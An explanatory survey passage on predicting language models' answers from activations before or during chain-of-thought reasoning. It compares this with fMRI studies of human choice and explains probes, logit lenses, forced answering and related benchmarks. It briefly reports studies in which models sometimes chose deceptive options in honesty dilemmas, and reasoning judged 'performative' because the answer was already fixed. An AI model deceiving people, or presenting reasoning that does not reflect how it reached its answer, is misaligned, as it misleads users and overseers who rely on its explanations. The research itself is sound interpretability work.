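Information theory gives a way to say how much of a choice a decoder has predicted. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. A choice between two equally common options therefore starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If a decoder is right with probability *p*, and equally often wrong in both directions, its guess supplies

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

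For *p* = 0.6, this gives 1 − 0.442 − 0.529, or about 0.03 bits, which leaves about 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the choice. Near chance, the information grows roughly with the square of the margin over 50%, so a small difference in accuracy can mean a proportionally larger difference in information.

| Accuracy | Bits supplied, out of 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Guessing |
| 57% | 0.014 | Bode and colleagues, just before the reported decision |
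| 60% | 0.029 | Upper end of the range for the 2008 fMRI experiment |
| 70% | 0.12 | Fried and colleagues, left or right |
| 82% | 0.32 | A probe with an AUC of 0.9, under the earlier assumptions |
| 100% | 1 | Perfect prediction |

Even these small values overstate how well the fMRI studies could predict a single choice. Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, warn that accuracy on pooled patterns is not comparable with accuracy on single choices. A run contained about ten presses, so each pattern averaged about five presses. If the noise in those five was independent, 60% accuracy on the average corresponds to about 55% on a single press, or less than 0.01 bits. This estimate is rough, but it shows that the experiments were far from reliably predicting a person's next press.

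An average accuracy of 60% is also compatible with two situations. The brain may lean slightly towards one button on every trial, and the person then presses that button six times in ten. Or the person may decide seconds early on only one trial in five. If the decoder is always right on those trials and at chance on the rest, its average accuracy is also 60% (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). Pooling patterns over a run makes the two situations indistinguishable.

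The second situation is plausible. Bode and colleagues asked participants how often they had decided early and then waited before pressing, on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always). The average was 0.9, which the researchers interpreted as rarely. But nine of the eleven gave a rating above zero, so a few conscious decisions made in advance may have contributed to the decoding score. However, in the 2008 experiment, the motor cortex held no information about the button before the reported decision. Bode and colleagues argue that it would have if people had been planning their presses.

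### Predicting a choice from the previous one

People are bad at behaving randomly. When they try, they switch between two options too often, and this habit makes their next choice partly predictable without any brain recording. Lages and colleagues illustrate the point with ten choices between adding (A) and subtracting (S):

S A A A S A S A S S

The sequence has five of each option, but S follows A three times out of five, and A follows S three times out of four. Someone who always predicts a switch gets six of the nine transitions right. With a coin toss for the first choice, the expected score is 65%. This score is inflated because the example uses the same ten choices to find and test the rule, but people do have a habit of switching.

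Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, repeated the button task without a scanner. Twenty students made 32 presses each. They kept the 12 students who met the balance rule from the 2008 experiment and trained a support vector machine to predict each press from the one before. It was right 61.6% of the time, about as often as the decoders that used brain activity. With 19 of the 20 students included, accuracy fell to 55.4%, which was not reliably above chance. In a second experiment, where participants chose between adding and subtracting, the previous choice predicted the next with 64.1% accuracy.

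Allefeld and colleagues, from Haynes's group, then checked the group's own data for the same habit. They found that the previous choice predicted the next one 64% of the time in the 2008 experiment and 62% of the time in the 2013 one. In the button task, people switched on about 65% of trials. An observer who knew the last two choices would still have had 0.94 bits of uncertainty about the next one in the button task, and 0.965 bits in the adding and subtracting task. Knowing those choices therefore reduced uncertainty by about 0.06 and 0.035 bits, at least as much as a decoder with 60% accuracy would.

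The objection is that the fMRI decoder may have been detecting a person's earlier presses. If some brain region still holds a trace of a left press, that trace would predict that the next press will be right, because people tend to switch. The prediction would work even if nothing in the brain had yet begun to favour right. Using equal numbers of left and right presses doesn't remove the problem, because most left presses would still follow a right press. A decoder on a language model can likewise succeed by detecting a feature of the question that is only correlated with the answer.

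The timing of the fMRI signal counts against this explanation. A trace of the last press should be strongest soon after that press and then fade, but decoding began at chance and improved as the next press approached. Lages and Jaworska acknowledge this and say their results are not enough to dismiss the fMRI findings. They add that waiting times vary and are often short. When researchers align the scans to the next press, traces of the previous one could therefore cluster in the same few seconds.

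A direct test is to ask whether the early brain activity predicts the previous press better than the next one. If it contains only a trace of the previous press, it should do so by a wide margin. Suppose a decoder reads the previous press correctly with probability *q*, and the previous press predicts the next with 64% accuracy. The decoder then predicts the next press with accuracy

0.64q + 0.36(1 − q).

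To reach 60%, *q* must be about 0.86, and to reach the 62% from the adding task, it must be about 0.92. Pooling over runs changes these values of *q* somewhat, but they remain far above 60%.

Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, ran this test on both data sets by keeping the brain activity the same, shifting the labels by one trial and retraining the decoder. The retrained decoder found no information about the previous choice in any of the predictive regions, and its accuracy was significantly lower than for the upcoming choice. A lingering trace of the last press is therefore a poor explanation of the fMRI results.

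Lages and Jaworska had also suggested that the decoder might detect an intention to switch or to repeat. Switches from left to right alternate with switches from right to left, so the two kinds are about equally common. An intention to switch would therefore reveal about as much about the previous button as about the next, but in the shifted test the decoder found no information about the previous one. The two experiments included only 12 and 17 people, however, so the test could have missed a weak effect. Lages and colleagues had recommended either separate analyses for each previous response or a permutation test. Soon and colleagues considered a permutation test unnecessary because their decoder scored the expected 50% at times when it should have had no information.

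Choice history may still matter in another way, because the brain could use the last choice to produce the next, as when someone vaguely feels that it is time for the other button. The early activity would then carry real information about the coming press, and that information would come from a habit. Soon and colleagues say that neighbouring trials must be causally linked in some way, since choices do not come out of nowhere.

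### A bias and a decision

A bias makes one option more likely, but the choice stays open until the person decides. In *Abstract perceptual choice signals during action-linked decisions in the human brain* (2023), brain activity carried a small amount of information about each person's choice before the stimulus appeared, but none about which stimulus was coming. Because people could not yet have judged the stimulus, the early information must have reflected a bias towards one of the answers.

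Suppose such a leaning raises the chance of answering A from 50% to 60% when the stimulus is too faint to judge. A decoder that reads the leaning will be right 60% of the time on faint stimuli. If the stimulus is instead clearly B, the person will almost always say B despite the leaning, whereas someone who had already decided on A would say A whatever appeared. A leaning and a decision can look the same in the early recording, so an experimenter tells them apart by changing the stimulus that follows.

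*Predeliberation activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum* (2013) points out that the choices in the button-task experiments had no consequences and that people had no reason to prefer either option. A slight bias towards the left button may well determine the choice, because no later evidence arrives that could overturn it. A weak bias and an early decision can therefore produce the same data.

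The gradual rise in accuracy has at least three possible explanations. Bode and colleagues found that frontopolar patterns grew more alike from one scan to the next as the reported decision approached, and they suggest that the activity drifts slowly towards a threshold at which the person becomes aware of deciding. A process that drifts at random between two options, like Rusconi and Valleriani's simulated walker, also becomes easier to predict as it nears one of them, even though it can still reverse. Guggisberg and Mottaz suggest that the early signals belong to a stage of conscious evaluation that people don't report because it isn't final.

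In the review *Decoding and predicting intentions* (2011), Haynes argues that the early information suggests a chain of causes can run outside awareness before a person decides. This could be true whether the information reflects a bias or a decision. When the first results came out, the researchers warned that they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person could reverse a decision that these regions had prepared (Medical Xpress, 2008).

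## A model's answer read before its reasoning begins

Pre-reasoning decoding means predicting a language model's final answer from its activations at the last token before the chain of thought begins. Because the reasoning starts at a known token, these activations clearly come before it. In the button experiments, researchers could only estimate when the predictive activity arose.

For question *i*, let *x*ᵢ be the activation at that token in one layer, and let *a*ᵢ be the answer the model gives after reasoning, whether right or wrong. A researcher trains a decoder to predict *a*ᵢ from *x*ᵢ on some questions and tests it on others. A decoder trained on the correct answers instead would measure how well the activations predict the correct answer.

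The recording also has to come from before the reasoning begins. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) decoded models' choices in simple two-player games with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.87. For one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the recordings came from after the reasoning, and the paper treats that model's signal as a trace of a choice already made. A decoder can succeed at that point even if the reasoning entirely determined the choice.

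### The difference-of-means probe

Cox and colleagues' probe, described earlier, is the average activation before a yes minus the average before a no. With that difference as *w*, a new activation *x* gets the score

s(x) = (x · w) / (|x| |w|),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two.

Here x · w is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |x| is the length of *x*, the square root of x · x.

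Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Before three training questions that the model went on to answer yes, the activations were (3, 1), (5, 1) and (4, 4), with an average of (4, 2). Before three that it answered no, they were (1, 3), (2, 5) and (0, 4), with an average of (1, 4). The probe is then

w = (4, 2) − (1, 4) = (3, −2),

and its length is √13, or about 3.61. A high first number therefore counts towards yes and a high second number towards no. Four held-out questions get these scores:

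| Activation | Model's later answer | x · w | Length of x | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | yes | 10 | 4.12 | 0.67 |
| (2, 2) | yes | 2 | 2.83 | 0.20 |
| (3, 2) | no | 5 | 3.61 | 0.38 |
| (1, 2) | no | −1 | 2.24 | −0.12 |

The yes case has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a yes case and a no case, so the AUC is 0.75. The activation (4, 4) would score the same as (2, 2) because the cosine depends only on direction.

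The method has almost nothing to tune, which limits how far it can fit chance patterns in the training questions. It is also crude, because it ignores variation within each group. If the first number varied wildly within both groups, the gap between its averages would be an unreliable guide, but the probe would still give it full weight.

### The logistic probe

A logistic probe learns its weights by trial and error. Esakkiraja and colleagues used one to predict whether a model would call a tool, meaning an outside function such as a weather service. The probe turns an activation into a probability:

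p(tool) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · x)).

If w · x is 0, the probability is 50%. If it is 2, the probability is about 88%, and if it is −2, about 12%.

Training adjusts *w* to reduce a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the probe gave to what happened. If the probe gives a tool call a 90% probability, the penalty is 0.11 if the model makes the call and 2.30 if it doesn't. Confident mistakes therefore get large penalties, and training gives little weight to numbers that vary a lot within both groups. The extra flexibility makes it easier to fit chance patterns, so the held-out score matters even more.

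### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens needs no labelled examples, because it reuses the model's own last step. That step compares the last-layer activation with a list of numbers for each possible next token. The lists together form the unembedding matrix, *W*. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the same step to the activation *h* from an earlier layer:

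scores = W · norm(h),

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before this step. The result shows which tokens the model would favour if the remaining layers did nothing.

Earlier layers may store the same information in a different arrangement, and the logit lens then returns nonsense. The tuned lens, introduced by Nora Belrose and colleagues in 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

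scores = W · norm(Ah + b).

The matrix *A* and the vector *b* are trained to make that layer's scores match the model's final next-token prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens is therefore partly a trained decoder, but it is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than labels supplied by a researcher.

Both lenses decode the next token, which limits their use before reasoning begins. After "Let's think step by step:", the next token is the first word of the reasoning, perhaps a footballer's name, and the yes or no comes many tokens later. A researcher who wants the final answer has to train a probe for it or make the model answer immediately. The logit lens can still help interpret a probe, because the probe's direction *w* is a list of numbers of the same length as an activation.

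### Yes-or-no questions

Cox and colleagues tested two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. All five are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers trained them to follow requests. The questions came from four tasks:

- Anachronisms asks whether a sentence contains something from the wrong period, such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima.
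- Social Chemistry asks whether an action is appropriate, such as "keeping things clean".
- Sports Understanding asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible.
- Logical Deduction describes the order of a few objects, such as three books on a shelf, and asks whether a statement about the order is plausible.

On Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, the probes were almost perfect, with AUCs between 0.988 and 1.000 in all five models. On Sports Understanding, four models had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96, and the smallest Qwen model had 0.81. Answers on Logical Deduction were much harder to predict, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.88.

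Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier to convert AUC to accuracy, an AUC of 0.69 corresponds to about 64% correct guesses, 0.88 to about 80%, and 0.996 to about 97%. The weakest result is only a little better than the fMRI decoders' roughly 60%, while the strongest is nearly always correct.

On Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, the reasoning that the models normally wrote almost never changed the answer that was predictable at the colon. If random differences between sampled chains of reasoning had often changed the answer, no decoder at the colon could have reached an AUC of 0.99. Different reasoning might have changed more answers, and misleading reasoning did change many on Anachronisms.

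Cox and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. Its AUC was above 0.9 on Anachronisms but considerably lower than the other models' on the remaining three tasks. Cox and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model works out more of its answer in the chain of thought, because its training rewards reasoning that leads to good results. This is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training, because it includes only one reasoning model, which also differs from the others in size and design.

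### What the yes-or-no probe represents

Cox and colleagues think *w* is more likely to represent a general concept, such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", than the model's record of the answer it is going to give. A model is unlikely to have an internal feature for the implausibility of one particular sentence about Lionel Messi, but it could well have one for implausibility in general. For a given question, that concept is enough to determine the answer.

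The probe cannot be reading the answer's letter, because the order of the options was randomized and each case was labelled by the meaning of its answer.

They also applied the logit lens to *w* and to its opposite, which points towards no, and listed the five highest-scoring tokens made up only of letters. For the smallest Qwen model on Social Chemistry, the tokens at the no end were "unacceptable", "incompatible", "prohibited", "inappropriate" and "denied". In the same model, "impossible" appeared at the yes end for Anachronisms and at the no end for Sports Understanding. The concept reading predicts this switch, which would not occur if the direction simply meant "yes". An impossible combination makes the answer yes when the question is whether a sentence contains an anachronism, and no when the question is whether it is plausible.

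Many of the other lists are hard to interpret. The largest Qwen model's probe for Anachronisms had an AUC of 1.000, but the top tokens at its yes end were fragments such as "alic", "atatype" and "unami". Readers can easily pick out the meaningful words in such lists and ignore the rest, so the lens results are moderate support at best for the concept reading.

If the reading is right, it weakens the claim that the model has already decided. Recognizing that a sentence describes something impossible is part of understanding the question. This recognition makes one answer very likely, but it is not a separate act of choosing that answer. Steering along the same direction can flip the model's answer, so the concept probably affects the answer. But a successful probe alone does not identify a decision, as Han and colleagues argue.

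### Whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Their main benchmark, Nvidia's When2Call, contains 3,652 multiple-choice examples. Calling a tool is the right response in about 57% of them. In the others, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. The second benchmark combines parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard in which the available tools either fit the request or are irrelevant to it.

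In one example, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available function sets the volume. The probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.16 before the reasoning began, and Qwen3-4B then explained that it couldn't play the song. In another, a user wants a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the model has a function for finding hair stylists. The probe put the probability at 0.9992, and the model called the function.

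The researchers trained separate probes at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. Before any reasoning, the probes' AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in all four. It fell about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 again by the end.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by thinking. But the text also varies more between examples once the reasoning begins. Just before it, every example is at the same point in the same prompt template. A twentieth of the way in, one chain of thought may be restating the request while another is listing function parameters, and the activations mostly reflect those words. The choice may therefore be as settled as before but harder for a simple probe to detect.

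*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a related fall in probe accuracy for a model that decides whether and how to intervene. A probe identified which of five types of intervention a case involved with a balanced accuracy of 0.506 before the reasoning and 0.335 by the end of it, where chance is 0.2. The paper attributes this to features of the input partly fading as the model's activity shifts towards the decision. Some of what a probe finds before the reasoning may therefore reflect the request more than the response.

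Esakkiraja and colleagues also found that the probe's first reading agreed with its reading at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. This adds little to the AUCs, because the late reading matches the model's actual decision almost perfectly, so agreement with it is nearly the same as the early probe's accuracy. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, AUCs of 0.90 and 0.95 correspond to accuracies of about 82% and 88%. Where the two readings disagree, the reasoning may have changed the choice, or the early probe may have misread it.

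Some of the tool decisions are also very easy. When2Call includes examples with no tools, where a probe only has to detect that the tool list is empty. A harder test would score the probe on requests where the right response is unclear.

GPT-OSS-20B again differed from the other models. Its decisions were strongly predictable before its reasoning began, but the early readings matched the final one less often than in the two main models. This difference appeared at both medium and high reasoning settings.

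### Arithmetic in one step and in several

Yes-or-no questions make it hard to tell which part of a problem a model has already solved. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, used short chains of equations to separate the parts. A typical problem is

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

Finding B takes one step, and finding A takes two. The model copies out the equations, replaces B with 5 and gets A = 6. "Think-to-talk" in the title means solving the problem before explaining it, and "talk-to-think" means solving it while explaining.

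The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at every token position and layer, using 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000. Each probe scores the ten digits and predicts the one with the highest score. The researchers counted a variable as solved at the first position where some layer's probe was more than 90% accurate. The labels were the correct values, not the models' own answers, but the two nearly always matched because the models solved almost every problem.

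In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the reasoning found B with 99.7% accuracy and A with 54.7%. During the reasoning, a probe could find A with 100% accuracy. The same contrast appeared in all the problem types:

| Steps needed | Example | Best accuracy before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One | B in A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | 99.7% |
| Two | A in the same problem | 54.7% |
| Three | A in A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | 25.1% |

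The order of the equations does not explain the result. When the problem began with A = 2 + 3 followed by B = 1 + A, the model had enough information to compute B by the end of the second equation, but the best probe identified B's value only 52.1% of the time before the reasoning began.

The 25.1% for three-step problems may reflect little actual calculation. Guessing among ten digits gives 10%, but every value in these problems has to be a single digit, which rules out some answers. If A = 7 + B, for example, A can only be 7, 8 or 9. A probe that used such restrictions could do much better than 10%. The roughly 55% for two-step problems is harder to explain this way and suggests that the model sometimes gets part of the way to the answer.

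Kudo and colleagues found much the same pattern in other Qwen, Yi, Llama and Mistral models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Before the reasoning began, accuracy on the two-step variable ranged from 40% to 73%. On the one-step variable it was above 90% in every model except the smallest, where it was 86.5%.

The models also solved parts of problems that they did not need to solve. One type of problem included a third equation that was irrelevant to the question, and the worked examples in the prompt showed that it could be ignored. A probe could still find the unneeded variable's value with 99.1% accuracy before the reasoning began. The best accuracy fell to 34.5% once it had begun. So a value that a probe can read before the reasoning may be one that the model computed routinely and does not use.

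These models are old and the problems are artificial, but the experiment is still useful because the researchers controlled exactly how many steps each answer needed. Altering the activations that held the one-step values also affected the final answer.

### Forecasts of real events

A model can't derive a forecast the way it can derive an answer in arithmetic, so it has to weigh evidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies models that the AI company Eternis trained to predict news events. A typical question is which stadium will host the second leg of Rangers' Champions League tie against Club Brugge. Most prompts include several news articles, and the model gives a short answer and a probability that the answer is right.

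The study's probes read the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model and predict whether its forecast will be correct, not which forecast it will make. At the end of the prompt, their AUC was already about 0.76, roughly the same as late in the reasoning. The probes can therefore estimate how likely the model is to be right before it starts reasoning, though several answers may still be possible at that point.

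To find a model's answer before it reasons, Sarfati and colleagues used forced answering, which means cutting the chain of thought short and making the model answer at once. Here they left out the reasoning entirely, giving a 32-billion-parameter model an empty reasoning section followed by the opening of an answer. The model's immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets of later questions.

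The researchers conclude that the forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins. The 67% match rate could understate or overstate this. In a separate test, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoned answers matched its own most common answer in 66% of runs at temperature 0.2, and in fewer at higher temperatures. If the larger model varies similarly, some of the mismatches come from sampling, and reasoning changes fewer than a third of the answers. But two answers can also match because the model independently reaches the same obvious conclusion with and without reasoning.

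The immediate answer also comes with a spread of alternatives. Sarfati and colleagues took the eight most probable candidates, scaled their probabilities *p*ᵢ to add up to 1, and measured the spread by the entropy,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

*H* is 0 when one candidate has all the probability, 0.69 when two share it equally, and 2.08 when all eight do. On the test questions, *H* ranged from 0 to about 2.1, so before reasoning, the model put nearly all the probability on one answer for some questions and spread it almost evenly over all eight for others.

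Sarfati and colleagues divided the 302 test questions into thirds by entropy. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% in the lowest third, from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% in the highest third. They describe reasoning as useful mainly in the middle third, but the highest third gained just as much, and with about 100 questions in each third, the differences between the gains could be due to chance. A simple classifier that used entropy and a few related measures to decide when to skip the reasoning saved 30% to 47% of the generated tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

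Reasoning mostly reinforced the answer that was already most probable, raising its probability on 67% of questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and ended with the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The right answer was usually not among the candidates, so the model lacked the information and more reasoning could not supply it.

### Moral and value-laden choices

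Cox and colleagues found some of their highest AUCs, 0.993 to 0.998, on Social Chemistry, a test of moral judgement. Most of its questions are about everyday conduct that people largely agree on, and the models answered 79% to 90% of the questions correctly without reasoning.

Other work suggests that models can form a simple moral judgement without written reasoning. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) asked models for a good-or-bad judgement and used another variant of the logit lens to follow it through the layers. In Llama and Qwen models, the gap between the two verdicts reached half its final size between 60% and 90% of the way through the layers. Moral judgements did not form consistently earlier or later than other normative judgements or descriptive ones.

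Dilemmas are less settled. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models choices between honesty and deception in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers compared the probability of each option when the model answered immediately with its probability after the model had reasoned for a set number of sentences.

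The models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they answered immediately. Reasoning made them more likely to choose it, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments in which people tended to become less honest when they had time to deliberate.

Rewording the dilemma, sampling the reasoning again or adding noise to the activations also flipped deceptive answers much more often than honest ones. A model's immediate preference is therefore a good guide to its final answer when it favors honesty, but further processing may reverse a preference for deception.

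*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested cases in which a model's choice of action conflicts with its own moral judgement. Asking the model to consider what was at stake before acting moved its choice towards that judgement more than an unrelated task of the same length did. This moral reasoning cut the probability of the option that violated a norm to about 30% of its level after the unrelated task in Llama-3.1, and to about 72% in OLMo-3. The comparison separates the effect of the reasoning's content from that of the extra computation that any text of the same length provides. For these choices, a decoder that only detected the model's first inclination would often have predicted the wrong action.

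Probes can also detect morally relevant information other than a verdict. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) used them to identify which ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, a model was applying at each step of its reasoning. Two models can apply the same framework and reach different conclusions, so identifying the framework doesn't mean that the conclusion is available early.

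### Where early decoding works best

Cox and colleagues note that their probes did best on tasks where reasoning was least useful. Averaging their results over the five models gives a slightly different picture:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Sports Understanding | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
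| Logical Deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

Reasoning helped about as much on Sports Understanding (9.4 points) as on Logical Deduction (9.7 points), but the AUCs were far apart. Accuracy without reasoning fits the AUCs better, since early decoding was strongest where the models could already answer well without reasoning and weakest where they could not. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the arithmetic results show the same pattern and suggest a reason for it. A model has a fixed number of layers to process each token. One addition fits within them, but a longer calculation usually requires the model to write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step.

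In another test, Cox and colleagues took questions a model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. On Logical Deduction, no more than 20% of the answers changed in any model, even though the probes had struggled to predict them. Choosing only correct answers favours easier questions, which explains part of this discrepancy. The model also keeps computing as it processes the words that introduce its answer, so it can work out an answer that was not yet readable at the colon.

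The pattern also reverses when the two Gemma models are compared on Logical Deduction. Reasoning raised the larger model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, the biggest gain in the experiment, yet its AUC of 0.878 was the highest on that task. Reasoning did not improve the smaller model's accuracy, which stayed at about 62%, and its AUC of 0.688 was the lowest. The smaller model's answers may have been closer to guesses that varied with the sampling, and no probe can predict a random draw in advance. A low AUC can therefore mean either that the model works out its answer while reasoning or that it never reaches a stable answer.

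## The point in the reasoning at which the answer is settled

Researchers look for commitment, the point in a model's chain of thought after which the rest of the reasoning no longer changes its answer. They check sentence by sentence which answer the model would give, because a probe that reads the answer before the reasoning begins can't show whether the reasoning could still have changed it.

### Commitment and decodability

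Suppose a model has written the first *i* sentences of its reasoning. A researcher could independently sample many continuations from that point and calculate *q*ᵢ(a), the share that end in answer *a*. If *q*ᵢ(B) is 0.8, the answer is already decodable, but the model has not committed to B, which would require a share close to 1.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, note that resampling can take too much compute for very large models and very long reasoning. Most researchers therefore use a method that needs less compute, taking a finished chain of thought and looking for the point at which its final answer becomes readable and stays readable. That point can come before the model commits to the answer, because the reasoning might still have gone differently and led to another answer.

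A probe's confident prediction can still change during the reasoning. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the command "print tuple[0]" outputs in Python 3. The command works in Python 2 but causes an error in Python 3. A probe trained to predict the final answer favoured the Python 2 answer from the start, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

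### Forced answering

Forced answering, which Sarfati and colleagues used before any reasoning, also works partway through. The researcher keeps the first *i* sentences of the reasoning, adds the marker that closes it, and then starts an answer with words such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model's probabilities for the next token show which answer it would give at that point. Repeating this after every sentence gives a series of answers, *A*₀, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, where *A*₀ is the answer without any reasoning and *A*ₙ is the answer after all of it.

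The method needs no training, but interrupting the model can affect the result. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that the added phrase pushes the model towards an answer it might otherwise have questioned. The model may also work out its answer while processing the phrase, as may have happened in Cox and colleagues' ellipsis test.

Interrupting a model can also make its answer look less settled than it is. In models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers matched the final answer less often in the second half of the reasoning than in the first. They suggest that a model stopped mid-calculation may rely too heavily on whatever it was working on. A probe can be misleading in a similar way if it detects the answer the model is about to mention.

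### Reading an answer in the middle of the reasoning

The probes described so far read one activation at a fixed place, usually the last token of the prompt. The same method does little better than guessing in the middle of a long chain of thought. Boppana and colleagues trained a linear probe on single tokens from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about four-option questions, and it predicted the final answer with 31.85% accuracy. Guessing gives about 28%, because the options are not equally common.

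A token in the middle of the reasoning may be a comma, part of a date or the first word of a digression. Its activation has to help predict the next word, but it need not also encode the answer, because the model can retrieve the answer from earlier tokens when needed. A probe that reads only one token's activation will therefore usually miss the answer.

An attention probe reads all the tokens so far and learns which ones to rely on. If *h*ⱼ is the activation at token *j*, the probe gives that token the weight

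αⱼ = exp(u · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(u · hₖ)

and combines the tokens into

c = Σⱼ αⱼ V hⱼ.

During training, the probe learns the list *u*, which determines how much each token counts, and the matrix *V*, which picks out the information about the answer. A last step turns *c* into a probability for each option. If *u* · *h* is 0 for the first two of three tokens and 3 for the third, their weights are about 4.5%, 4.5% and 91%, so the first two have little effect on the probe's output.

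Boppana and colleagues trained one attention probe per layer on chains of thought cut off at random points, so that each probe had to work at any length. The best probe reached 87.98% accuracy, compared with 31.85% for the single-token probe on the same questions. Both figures are averages over all positions in the reasoning.

A probe this flexible might work out the answer itself. To test this, the researchers trained an identical probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%, no better than guessing. This shows that the probe can't succeed without real information in the activations. But the probe adds up evidence from many tokens, and the model may not yet have combined that evidence into an answer.

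### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used the attention probe, forced answering, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received only the text of the reasoning so far. Gemini output the answer that the text indicated, or "N/A" if the text did not yet favour an option.

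The researchers used two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and most take several steps to answer.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the outside reader couldn't identify the answer until later. For example, when asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had given one option a probability above 90% before the model wrote any of this, and its prediction never changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because it reads like an attempt to find an answer that the model's activations already contain.

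On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probe and the outside reader in how fast accuracy rose along the reasoning was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

These numbers compare slopes, so 0.417 does not mean the probe was 41.7 points more accurate. If the probe's accuracy were always 20 points above the reader's, the difference would be zero. The near-zero value for GPQA-Diamond therefore shows that the text and the activations gained information about the answer at nearly the same rate, but the probe could still have been more accurate throughout. The contrast was weaker in GPT-OSS, where the values were 0.435 and 0.227.

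Two features of the set-up affect the size of the gap. The researchers instructed the outside reader to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early, which probably delayed its predictions. They also trained the probe on MMLU and applied it to GPQA-Diamond without retraining, which may have lowered its score there. The lack of retraining can't explain the whole contrast, because forced answering needs no training and gave slope differences of 0.505 and 0.010 for DeepSeek-R1.

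A further test stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence passed a threshold and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on both benchmarks, with 68% fewer tokens on MMLU at a 95% threshold and half as many tokens on GPQA-Diamond at an 80% threshold. Much of the later reasoning was therefore unnecessary for accuracy even on the hard questions, although new mistakes and corrected ones can cancel out in the overall accuracy.

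### Model size

Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU test on four smaller models as well. These are Qwen models whose developers trained them on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The probes' average accuracy over the whole chain of thought rose with size:

| Parameters | Best probe's accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55.4% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.8% |
| 32 billion | 73.4% |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1 itself) | 88.0% |

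In the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This is probably because larger models learned more of the answers in training, while smaller ones have to derive them by reasoning. The difficulty of a question therefore depends on the model.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, since the largest model also differs from the others in design and training. Many of the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed to learn anything, possibly because training was unstable, so those models' best scores may be too low.

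### Backtracking

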